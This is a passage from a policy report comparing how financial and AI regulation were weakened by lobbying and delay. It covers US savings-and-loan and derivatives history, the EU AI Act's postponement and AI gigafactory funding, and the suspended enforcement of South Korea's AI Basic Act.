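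Mutual savings banks had the same problem with old mortgages as the S&Ls, and their insurer, the FDIC, also let some weak ones stay open. But the FDIC had enough money to close failing banks, and it tightly controlled the weak ones it kept open. Some of these later failed, at a small fraction of the cost of the S&L failures. This suggests that keeping weak lenders open was less dangerous than letting them grow without supervision, though savings banks also had fewer chances to lend to Texan developers.

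### Derivatives

The second American case involved no public insurance at first. A *derivative* is a contract whose value depends on something such as an interest rate or the price of oil. A company with a variable-rate loan might agree with a bank to swap its changing payments for fixed ones. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, but by the late 1990s banks arranged most of them privately, in a market with a face value of more than $70 trillion. Face value greatly overstates the money at risk, because the parties to a swap usually exchange only the difference between two payments.

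In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulated futures exchanges and was chaired by Brooksley Born, published a paper asking whether private derivatives needed more rules. The paper proposed none, but asked for views on matters such as record-keeping, disclosure to customers and how much capital dealers should hold. The Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of the securities regulator publicly objected the same day, and the derivatives dealers also opposed the inquiry.

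The best argument against regulating swaps was legal. American law generally banned futures contracts made outside an exchange, so if the CFTC treated swaps as futures, companies that had lost money on them might argue in court that the contracts were void. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, also argued that professional traders could look after themselves. In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held huge derivative positions, nearly collapsed, and 14 financial firms put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly failure. The next month Congress nonetheless barred the CFTC from issuing new rules on swaps for several months. Brooksley Born, the CFTC's chair, left in 1999, and in December 2000 Congress exempted most private derivatives from regulation and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them.

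The market's face value then grew about sevenfold, to more than $670 trillion by mid-2008. The insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults, on more than $400 billion of debt. When the mortgage market collapsed, AIG could not meet its obligations. The government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it and eventually recovered the money with a profit. AIG's supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, which the 1989 law had created to replace the Bank Board.

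In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the crisis, required traders to report swaps and to put standard ones through a clearing house. A clearing house stands between the two parties and collects a deposit from each. The first clearing requirements took effect in March 2013, almost 15 years after Born's questions. These deposits would probably have forced AIG to stop selling swaps sooner, but they would not have prevented the bad mortgage loans that started the crisis.

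This market grew without subsidies, so the case fits the broad claim that growth creates the lobby. But growth explains only part of the outcome. Three of the most powerful financial officials in the country sided with the dealers, and they seem to have sincerely believed that markets would regulate themselves. Lobbying may have mattered less than a belief that the officials and the industry shared, as in Carrigan's account of the offshore drilling agency.

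### Does liberalisation lead to banking crises?

Studies of many countries can show whether the American pattern is typical. In *Financial Liberalization and Financial Fragility*, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (1998) studied 53 countries from 1980 to 1995. They counted a country as liberalised from the year it first freed some interest rates, then estimated the probability of a banking crisis, taking account of economic growth, inflation, interest rates and other influences.

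In one study of financial liberalisation, liberalised periods made up 63% of the observations but included 78% of the crises, so a crisis was about twice as likely in a liberalised year before adjusting for other influences. The link remained after adjustment. The study's model correctly flagged 20 of the 26 crises in liberalised systems, and it would not have flagged 11 of those 20 if the countries had not liberalised. Liberalisation had no significant effect when the study looked only at the first three years after it, so a government that checks its reform after two years may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

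Liberalisation was less dangerous in countries with strong institutions. It multiplied the estimated odds of a crisis by almost six in a country with the lowest score for law and order and by about 1.7 in a country with a middling score, but reduced them in a country with the top score. Corruption and weak enforcement of contracts also made liberalisation more dangerous. These scores measure how well a country enforces its laws in general, not whether it had trained bank examiners before it freed its banks.

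*Financial Reform and Banking Crises* (Shehzad and De Haan, 2009) examines supervision itself in 85 countries from 1973 to 2002. Where supervision was strong, recent liberalisation was associated with a lower risk of a *systemic crisis*, one that wipes out much or all of the banks' capital. This was true of freeing interest rates, credit, capital flows and bank ownership, but not of letting in new banks or opening securities markets. Without supervision, liberalisation had no clear effect, a milder result than Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache's. Outside the rich countries, supervision improved more slowly than liberalisation advanced.

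*Supervision* is also a broad term. *Financial liberalization and bank risk taking* covers 4,333 banks in 83 countries and finds that capital requirements reduced the harm from liberalisation in both rich and poor countries, while official supervision helped only in developing countries. A rule that makes owners risk their own money may therefore reduce the harm more than extra inspectors would, as the example of the insolvent lender suggests.

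The longest record, *Financial Liberalizations, Booms, and Crashes* (Grimm, Schularick and Verner, 2026), covers 386 changes to banking rules in 18 rich countries between 1946 and 2020. It separates reforms that directly allowed more lending, such as the removal of credit ceilings, from the rest. Reforms that allowed more lending raised national income for two to four years, but income returned to its earlier trend after about eight years. By then, the cumulative risk of a financial crisis was 10 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Other banking reforms did not cause the same boom and bust.

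Grimm and colleagues calculate that the temporary boom is worth the added risk unless people are unusually averse to risk, so they do not conclude that governments should have kept the controls. Neither their study nor the others test whether supervisors were ready before each reform, so the best evidence on order is indirect. Countries that had good supervision or strong courts when they liberalised had fewer crises, but such countries may also have been better governed in other ways.

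### Lenders that lobbied

Unlike these studies, *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) measures lobbying. It matches lobbying reports from the United States before 2008 with records of mortgage lending by almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas. Lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. For a household earning $50,000, the difference was about $7,500 on an average loan of just under $100,000. Lenders that increased their lobbying also expanded their lending faster and sold a faster-growing share of their loans to investors. In 2008 borrowers fell behind on their payments more often in areas where lobbying lenders had grown fastest.

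Risky lenders may have more reason to lobby, and Igan and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof of causation. They ran two helpful checks. Lenders that lobbied on other financial matters, such as money laundering, did not make larger loans relative to borrowers' income. And when states passed laws against abusive lending, the lenders that lobbied most cut their loan sizes more than others did. The second check matters more here because it suggests that rules restrained the lenders that were trying to prevent them.

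*Three's Company* (Igan and Mishra, 2011) examined whether lobbying changed votes on 47 financial bills from 1999 to 2006 by looking for members of Congress who switched sides when a similar bill came back. A large increase in lobbying (one standard deviation) went with a 37-percentage-point rise in the chance of switching towards deregulation. If a lobbyist had once worked for the member, the chance was 2.5 points higher, and each extra dollar of lobbying counted for twice as much. But *Making Friends* (2011), their summary of the research in the magazine *Finance & Development*, reported that extra spending mattered less when the lobbyist already had such a connection. The general link between lobbying and votes is therefore more trustworthy than the finding about how connections change the effect of spending.

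The summary also reports that bills to tighten regulation were three times less likely to become law than bills to loosen it. A later review, *Bank Lobbying* (Igan and Lambert, 2019), concludes that the evidence as a whole is consistent with capture. It remains hard to tell whether lobbyists won votes through pressure or by persuading members with information, since many people in 2005 sincerely believed that house prices would not fall nationwide.

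### Crises without an American lobby

Other countries had similar crises without the same political history. Norway and Sweden freed bank lending in the mid-1980s, credit boomed, and both had severe banking crises by the early 1990s. Kaminsky and Reinhart found that liberalisation came before about 70% of the banking crises in their sample, according to *Regulation, Financial Crises and Liberalization Traps*. These crises fit the idea that freedom before supervision is dangerous, but inexperience can explain them without a lobby that blocks the rules. Bankers had spent decades rationing credit under government limits and had little practice in judging risky borrowers, and supervisors were just as new to assessing the banks.

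Early supervision can also fail. Before the 2008 crisis, Spain's central bank had a reputation for strictness and made banks build up reserves in good years. The property crash still ruined many Spanish savings banks, several of which had regional politicians on their boards.

The lobby's power also had limits. S&Ls resisted tighter rules for years, then lost their regulator and much of their freedom in a single law. Derivatives dealers won their fight against regulation in 2000 but lost it in 2010. In both cases, a crisis made it politically possible to pass rules that the industry had been able to block, but only after the losses had happened.

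### How long the window stays open

The British government freed bank lending in 1971. A property boom followed, and in 1973 a crisis among smaller lenders made the government reverse course. It brought back limits on interest rates and added the "Corset", a scheme that penalised banks for growing too fast and lasted until 1980. In the United States, the laws that followed the S&L crisis led to a period of stability until 2008, according to Federal Reserve History's *Savings and Loan Crisis*. Congress mostly kept those laws, but by 2000 it was lifting other restrictions, including those on derivatives.

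Even after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, Dodd-Frank passed the Senate with only 60 votes, the minimum needed to end debate. Several of its main provisions have since been weakened.

| Provision of the 2010 law | What happened later |
| --- | --- |
| Banks had to move some riskier derivatives out of their insured business | Congress repealed most of it in December 2014, before banks had fully complied |
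| Stricter supervision for every bank with more than $50 billion in assets | Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion in 2018 |
| Limits on banks' trading for their own profit | Congress exempted most small banks in 2018, and regulators later relaxed the limits for others |
| Independent funding for a new consumer finance agency | Congress cut the maximum by almost half in July 2025 |
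| Clearing of standard swaps | Remains in force |

Some House members who had voted for the law later voted to weaken it. *How Much Can the U.S. Congress Resist Political Money?* describes the links between these switches and campaign contributions from the financial sector as "direct and substantial". As with the mortgage lenders, the contributions may have gone to members who already sympathised with banks, though their earlier votes for the law make that less likely.

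The clearing rule may have lasted partly because it created businesses with an interest in keeping it. Clearing houses earn fees on every swap the law sends them, and big dealers have already paid for the systems they need. The other provisions in the table mostly imposed costs on banks, and the people they protected had little reason to organise. Dewatripont and Roland's advice to build a constituency for each reform may therefore also apply to the months after a crash, when a government briefly has the votes to pass nearly any rule.

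In 2015, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank asked Congress for a higher threshold. The bank later grew to about $209 billion in assets, below the new automatic threshold set by the 2018 law, and failed in March 2023, costing the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion. The Federal Reserve's own review attributed the failure to the bank's managers, slow supervisors and the looser standards that followed the 2018 law. The old rules might not have saved the bank, because the official stress tests of the time assumed that interest rates would fall, and it failed after they rose.

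This time there was little opportunity to tighten the rules. Regulators proposed higher capital requirements for large banks in July 2023, and the banks campaigned against them, partly with television advertisements. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve said it would roughly halve the planned increase for the largest banks. By 2025 American authorities aimed to free up $2.6 trillion of additional lending through deregulation, according to a Financial Times report that Grimm and colleagues cite.

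## European Union: rules adopted first, then investment, then delay

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, before it promised the industry large sums of public money and without an AI disaster to prompt it. In July 2026 it postponed the Act's most demanding duties, and three days later it invited bids for up to seven publicly supported computing centres. In the United States, Congress began to loosen the Dodd-Frank Act within a few years, even though that law followed a financial crash.

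### What the AI Act requires

The Act bans a few uses of AI outright. An employer may not use AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and no company may scrape faces from the internet to build a recognition database. A company that violates a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

High-risk uses stay legal, but the developer has to assess the risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Some of these uses are in sensitive areas, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. Others are AI components in products that already need an outside safety check, such as medical devices and lifts.

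Makers of general-purpose AI models have to document how they trained a model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the South Korean threshold. Under separate transparency rules, chatbots must make clear that they are machines, and developers of image or text generators must mark the output as artificial.

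Legislators staggered these duties over three years from August 2024. The gaps gave standards bodies time to work out, for example, how a developer should test recruitment software for bias, but also gave opponents time to organise.

### Promised billions and committed billions

The EU had funded AI research for years, and in 2024 it began to open its supercomputers to AI start-ups. The large promises came in February 2025, when the Commission announced InvestAI, which was supposed to raise €200 billion. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of companies and investors, had pledged €150 billion of that. In April the Commission followed with its AI Continent Action Plan, which covered computing power, data, skills and wider use of AI in industry.

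The plan's most expensive part is the gigafactories, which would train and run large models. According to the European Commission, an informal call drew 77 proposals from 16 countries. The formal call opened on 30 July 2026. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), it covers four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each. Stan (2026) writes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that one of the larger sites would have about four times the power of the biggest data centre now running in the EU.

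The sums in the announcements differ a great deal from the sums that anyone has committed.

| Amount | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €200 billion | InvestAI as a whole, public and private | A target |
| €30 billion | Gigafactories, public and private | A target |
| €20 billion | Private share of the gigafactories | Expected from the winning bidders |
| €10 billion | EU and national share | An upper limit |
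| €4 billion | EU money for the second phase | Depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028 |
| €1 billion | EU money for the first phase | Committed, and member states must at least match it |

According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU and national governments will support the gigafactories by promising in advance to buy computing time. The EU's promise can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. For €4 billion of equipment, the EU could promise up to €680 million, and national governments would promise at least as much. The operator has to finance construction itself, but it can show lenders that it has a guaranteed customer.

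The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says the gigafactories should start operating within 18 months. Most payments would therefore begin in 2028, after the postponed duties on recruitment software are due to apply. If support is dated from when it is paid, the gigafactories still come after the rules.

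The investment is also behind schedule. The Commission moved the deadline for AI gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It then set separate deadlines for the two lots. Bidders in the first have until 4 February 2027, because some governments had not finished their budget procedures. Bidders in the second have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

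Once built, these centres could still change the politics of the rules. The Spanish bid includes the national and Catalan governments, Telefónica, Banco Santander and the building company ACS, so two governments would be partners in an AI business. The tender also allows global cloud companies to be large early customers, which Open Future criticises because the programme is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on them. A government might then have to enforce the AI Act against the main tenant of a centre it helped to launch.

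### From refusal to proposal

The campaign for a delay became public in the summer of 2025. In June the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause and complained that the Act was taking effect without common standards. On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, sent a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The EU AI Champions Initiative, the Commission's partner in the investment plan five months earlier, organised the letter.

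The Commission refused the next day, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said there would be no pause and no grace period. The duties on general-purpose models applied on schedule that August. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report had shaped the Commission's economic programme, called for a pause on the duties on high-risk systems. The same day, the Commission opened a call for evidence on simplifying its digital rules. France and Germany backed a 12-month delay on 18 November.

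On 19 November the Commission published its proposed regulation, which needed approval from the European Parliament and Council. The Commission cited the late standards and delays in appointing the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the Act and approve the bodies that check products. It argued that these delays would make compliance cost more than legislators had expected. It estimated that its changes would save companies, governments and the public between €297 million and €433 million.

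That sum is less than a tenth of the cost of one gigafactory, which suggests that companies were lobbying less over paperwork than over uncertainty, such as whether a regulator might later order them to withdraw a product.

The Commission consulted widely but worked quickly. Three consultations in the spring of 2025 drew 718 responses, and the call for evidence, which closed only 36 days before the proposal appeared, drew 513 more. Officials also held what the Commission called "a large number of bilateral meetings" with stakeholders. The Commission did no formal impact assessment because it regarded the changes as technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing. In a joint letter that also covered planned changes to privacy law, 127 civil society groups and trade unions disagreed, warning of the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history.

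### Spring 2026

The Commission wanted high-risk duties to start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than a fixed final date. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both rejected this in March 2026 and adopted fixed dates instead. This gave companies certainty, but the EU gave up the chance to start earlier if the standards were ready quickly.

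The two institutions disagreed more about products. The Parliament wanted AI in every kind of regulated product to fall under that product's safety law instead of directly under the Act. A negotiating session at the end of April failed, largely over this question. A second attempt in early May produced a compromise that made this change only for machinery. National ambassadors confirmed the compromise on 13 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026). After the formal votes in June, the Digital Omnibus became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

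| Duty | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission can fine makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI output, for systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
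| Marking AI output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The 16-month delay for recruitment software will have effects beyond those 16 months, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start. A recruitment program that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on sale without meeting these duties until somebody significantly changes its design. Under the original date, only programs on sale before August 2026 would have been exempt. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they were on the market before the duties started.

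American ethanol plants won a similar exemption in 2007. The European exemption will probably shrink faster, because AI developers revise their products far more often than distillers rebuild their plants. How fast it shrinks depends on what regulators count as a significant change.

### Who got what

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces each main change to the institution that wanted it. Legislators often settled on a stricter rule than the Commission had proposed.

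| Question | Commission's proposal | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must companies support AI training for their staff? | No, governments should encourage it | Yes, but without guaranteeing a result |
| Must developers register systems in high-risk areas that they judge not to be high-risk? | No | Yes, with less information |
| When may companies use sensitive personal data to look for bias? | When necessary | When strictly necessary |
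| How much extra time do existing systems get for marking AI output? | Six months | Four months |
| Is AI that makes sexual images without consent banned? | Not mentioned | Yes |

The ban on sexual images followed a scandal at the turn of the year, when users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok undress women and children in photographs. Cuatrecasas credits the Council with proposing the ban first, while Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, credits the Parliament. The ban covers systems designed to make such images, and also general image generators whose developers have not taken reasonable precautions. After the European data protection authorities objected in January to dropping registration and loosening the test for sensitive data, legislators kept both safeguards.

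Negotiators gave manufacturers more than the Commission had proposed by adding the special treatment of machinery and the narrower definition of a safety component. Machine manufacturers will still face AI requirements, but the Commission has to write them into machinery law by August 2028. The outcome suits mechanical engineering, one of Germany's largest industries. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets also received simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, as the Commission had proposed.

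Enforcement of some duties became stronger. The Commission's AI Office now has sole authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and over AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the Office's powers to inspect companies on site and to recover the cost of proving a breach. The Commission had estimated that the Office would need 53 staff for its new tasks, including 15 it could transfer from other work.

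### Why the EU gave way

The official explanation for the delay is that standards were late, and this accounts well for which duties were postponed. Makers of general-purpose models could rely on a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, and their duties stayed on time, while developers of high-risk systems had nothing similar and their duties were postponed. But the Act does not require companies to use the standards, which only make it easier to prove compliance, and the Commission could have written temporary specifications itself. The governments that voted for the delay had also caused some of the lateness by being slow to appoint authorities.

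Legislators also relaxed the duty to train staff, simplified registration and narrowed the definition of a safety component. Late technical standards cannot explain these changes, because none of them depended on the standards.

Lobbying is a better explanation for this part of the law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, counted €151 million a year in declared lobbying by digital companies in 2025, about a third more than in 2023. The figure covers lobbying on all digital laws, so it indicates how much pressure the industry could apply but not what it achieved on the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory also found that company employees and consultants made up more than half of the committee writing the AI standards, whose lateness justified the delay. Nobody has shown that these members slowed the work down.

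The signatories of the July 2025 letter asked for a two-year delay to the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The EU delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for most uses and 12 months for products, but did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

This last result makes it less likely that pressure from Washington was the main cause. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation in Paris, and that August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he disliked. The EU was vulnerable because it needs American chips for its gigafactories and had just said it intended to buy $40 billion worth. Yet the duties that fall most heavily on American developers stayed in place, and the AI Office gained powers over their products. American pressure may have encouraged the Commission to reopen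 the Act, but its influence on the text is hard to see.

The fear of falling behind the United States and China probably explains more than any of these on its own, since it could have produced both the subsidies and the lighter rules. The Commission justified the proposal partly by Europe's ambition to become "the AI continent", the name it had given its investment plan. In a consultation on AI policy that opened the day it published that plan, it also asked what made digital rules hard to follow.

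Most likely, late standards made some delay hard to avoid, and worry about competitiveness led the Commission to reopen other parts of the Act at the same time. Organised companies and campaigners then influenced the details.

The EU case gives little support to the narrow claim that public money creates the lobby. Airbus and ASML were large and well connected long before InvestAI, and no gigafactory funding had gone out when the law changed. The clearest link between promotion and lobbying is the EU AI Champions Initiative, which joined the Commission's investment plan in February 2025 and in July asked for a pause. That partnership may have made the Commission more willing to listen, but the initiative's members had their own reasons to object to the Act.

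### A law that opponents had to amend

Adopting the rules early meant that they would apply by default if legislators failed to agree on a delay, though it did not keep them on schedule. American derivatives dealers in 1998 had only needed to prevent a new rule, whereas European companies that wanted a delay in 2026 needed the Parliament and the Council to pass a new law before 2 August. Otherwise, the high-risk duties would have applied with the standards unfinished. The failure of the April session left the side that wanted the delay with less time to secure it.

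That deadline gave the Act's defenders something to bargain with, which may help explain why a law meant to ease the burden on companies also contains a new ban. The process was also public, so anyone could compare the Commission's proposal with the positions of the other two institutions and see which requests had succeeded. A regulator who quietly stops inspecting companies leaves much less evidence, as happened with the American savings and loans.

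The speed of the amendment weakened this protection. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, but the regulation amending it took less than eight months, with no impact assessment. Legislators facing a deadline had little time to check, for example, how many products the longer exemption would cover.

Most of the Act survived the Omnibus. The original bans, the duties on general-purpose models and most of the transparency duties are in force. The high-risk requirements remain law in somewhat narrower form, but they do not apply yet. The Commission's willingness to fine the makers of general-purpose models will matter more to them than anything in the Omnibus.

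Companies could ask for another delay before December 2027. Their case would be weaker if the remaining standards appear on time, and the Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates partly to prevent a further postponement. But the Commission is reviewing its digital laws as a whole in a "Digital Fitness Check", which gives critics of the Act another chance to seek changes to it. By late 2027 some of the gigafactories may be under construction, with national governments among their partners.

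## South Korea and Japan: promotion and safety in one law

South Korea and Japan each put support for the AI industry and safety measures into a single law, so on paper neither promotion nor safety came first. Japan's law has no fines. South Korea's does, but the science ministry suspended them on its own authority. Korean companies therefore only had to persuade a ministry, whereas European companies that wanted to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties needed a new law before a deadline.

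### What the Korean act offers and requires

Korean legislators introduced their first AI bill in July 2020. In late 2024 the main parties agreed to merge 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, according to the OECD. The act lets the government fund research, training data, staff training and help for start-ups, and designate districts for AI companies. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text (2025), one article deals only with finding more money to promote the industry.

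The duties depend partly on where a company's system is used. *High-impact AI* means a system that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in one of the areas the act lists. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the list includes drinking water, nuclear plants, medical devices, police use of face recognition, hiring, loans, school assessment and decisions about public services.

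| Duty | Who has it | How a breach leads to a fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell users in advance that a service runs on AI | Providers of generative or high-impact AI | Directly |
| Label AI output, and disclose realistic fakes clearly | Providers of generative AI | Only if the company disobeys an order to comply |
| Assess and reduce risks | Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Only if the company disobeys an order to comply |
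| Plan for risks, explain results, protect users, name a human supervisor and keep records for five years | Providers of high-impact AI | Only if the company disobeys an order to comply |
| Appoint a representative in Korea | Large foreign companies | Directly |

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The EU's top fine for breaking one of its bans is more than a thousand times as high. The Korean ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. This is a stronger power than the fine, because a week offline would cost the company behind a popular chatbot far more.

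If a company uses AI to decide on loans without telling borrowers, the ministry can fine it straight away. If the company never writes a risk plan, the ministry must first investigate and order it to write one, and can fine it only if it refuses. The duties that do most to prevent harm therefore depend on the ministry being willing to investigate.

### Public money

The support began before the act took effect. In 2025 the government budgeted about 1.5 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) for advanced AI chips, and in August it chose five groups, including Naver, SK Telecom and LG, to build national AI models with publicly funded computing power. It proposed 10.1 trillion won of AI spending for 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. A separate National Growth Fund is supposed to raise 150 trillion won over five years, half of it through government-backed bonds, and to put about 30 trillion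 into AI. Companies have so far received less than these budgets and targets.

On 21 July 2026, amendments to the AI Basic Act added another form of support. Public bodies must now consider AI products first when they buy, according to the Korean business newspaper 이데일리 (*AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). The amendments also added help for people who find AI hard to use. The lawyer 이 (2026) notes in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that the amendments created an official confirmation scheme for AI products sold to the state, separate from the ministry's procedure for confirming whether a system is high-impact.

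The state is therefore buying more AI while its own ministry holds back from enforcing the duties. Some of this AI will be high-impact, since the list of high-impact uses includes decisions about public services. APC and Jinbonet (2025), two digital-rights groups, report concerns about the government's use of AI to detect welfare fraud and monitor older people's health, particularly about privacy and consent.

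### How the suspension grew

Late in the process, at a subcommittee meeting on 21 November 2024, the ministry added an article that lets the science minister open "fact-finding investigations" into AI companies, according to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause*. Companies disliked this article more than the small fine. By the following April, the government was saying it might soften the article by decree, and Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported fears that a single investigation could cripple a start-up.

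In September 2025 the government rejected calls to suspend the act's regulatory provisions and instead offered a grace period on fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*). Ministry documents quoted in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (Min, 2025) describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", so the grace period differed less from a suspension than it might seem.

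At that point the ministry was promising to hold off on fines. In October Hwang Jeonga, a member of the governing Democratic Party, urged the minister to relax both the fines and the investigations because they could hold back the industry. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that start-ups felt real pressure over investigations and that the ministry was considering a grace period, Asia Economy reported. By the time the act took effect, the suspension covered investigations too. The exceptions included deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

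In a 2025 press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT said it had focused on promotion rather than regulation and had set only the minimum necessary requirements. It promised a help centre and planned to pay part of the cost when companies have their AI systems verified, certified or assessed for their impact on people's rights. Sharing these costs may make companies more willing to accept the rules.

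Min thinks the ministry also weakened the law in other ways. It could have added new areas to the high-impact list by decree, but it didn't. It set a computing threshold that Min expects very few models to reach. If the developer of a system has met its duties, a company that uses the system in its own service doesn't have to repeat them. Min calls the result "largely an empty shell". Min's piece overstates the grace period by calling it "multi-year", when the ministry had promised at least one year.

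*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, criticises the same law from the opposite side. It approves of the law's support for data and AI districts but objects that the definitions cover ordinary tools and that the duties reward paperwork over performance.

### The campaign for more time

On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation (KEF), which represents employers, asked the government to extend the suspension beyond January 2027. The request was one of 169 proposals it sent to a presidential committee on regulation, the finance ministry and the office that coordinates government policy. The government had not yet decided when 김 (2026) reported the request in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다*, an article in the trade newspaper Electronic Times.

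The KEF's main reasons for an extension were that companies can't tell exactly how to meet the transparency duties and that the ministry has not finalised its notice on what providers of high-impact AI must do. An AI developer quoted in the KEF's report feared having to rebuild a system designed to meet provisional criteria. The federation also argued that an extension would suit the act's original purpose, which it described as developing the industry.

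That description omits the protection of human rights and dignity, which the first article names before competitiveness in CSET's translation. But a law with both purposes makes the KEF's argument easier. A company that wants to avoid fines under a pure safety law has to argue against the law's aim, whereas under the AI Basic Act it can say that leniency serves the law's purpose.

Supporters of an extension also cite a survey of 101 start-ups, of which only 2%, or about two companies, said they had a compliance plan and were preparing. But organisers presented the survey at a National Assembly meeting in January 2026, so it describes start-ups around the time the act took effect, not after a year of guidance. A new survey with the same questions would be more useful to the government now.

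Large companies had asked for changes too. On 22 October the Federation of Korean Industries (FKI), the main association of large companies, called for a special law this year to support AI in robots and vehicles (류, 2026, *경제계 “피지컬 AI 지원법 연내 통과 시급”…내년 AI 정책과제 11건 건의*). A week later it proposed 19 changes to the AI Basic Act (박, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). One complaint was that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as a service for customers. The decree already exempts purely internal use from the notice and labelling duties, so the complaint is stronger for internal systems that might count as high-impact, such as software that screens job applicants.

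Legislators, as well as businesses, are pressing for changes to the law. Members of the National Assembly proposed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes eight of them, five of which would add protection. One of the five would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security, and another would treat AI that assigns work to employees as high-impact. A different bill would loosen the rules by exempting simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling. Sponsors of the stricter bills came from the governing party, the conservative opposition and the small Progressive Party, so neither main party sides only with industry.

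People harmed by AI also have a complaint about unclear rules. In November the lawyer Kang Ji-won said that the act does not make clear who is responsible when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident, and that victims have too few ways to get redress (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). An extension would give companies more time to deal with the uncertainty about responsibility, but it would not give victims more ways to get redress.

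### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Most of it took effect in June and the rest in September. The act creates an AI headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister, to draw up a national plan. Companies are asked to cooperate with government policy but face no penalty under the act if they don't. The government can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, give companies guidance or advice, and publish information, which in serious cases could include a company's name. By this report's definition, the act contains no safety rules, though Japan's privacy, copyright and criminal laws still apply to AI.

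The Japanese government had already promised, in November 2024, more than 10 trillion yen for chips and AI by fiscal year 2030. The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated 14 July, gives no budget of its own. It cites a government projection that public and private investment in chips, AI for particular industries and AI robots will total 101.6 trillion yen by fiscal year 2040, but that figure does not show how much taxpayers will provide.

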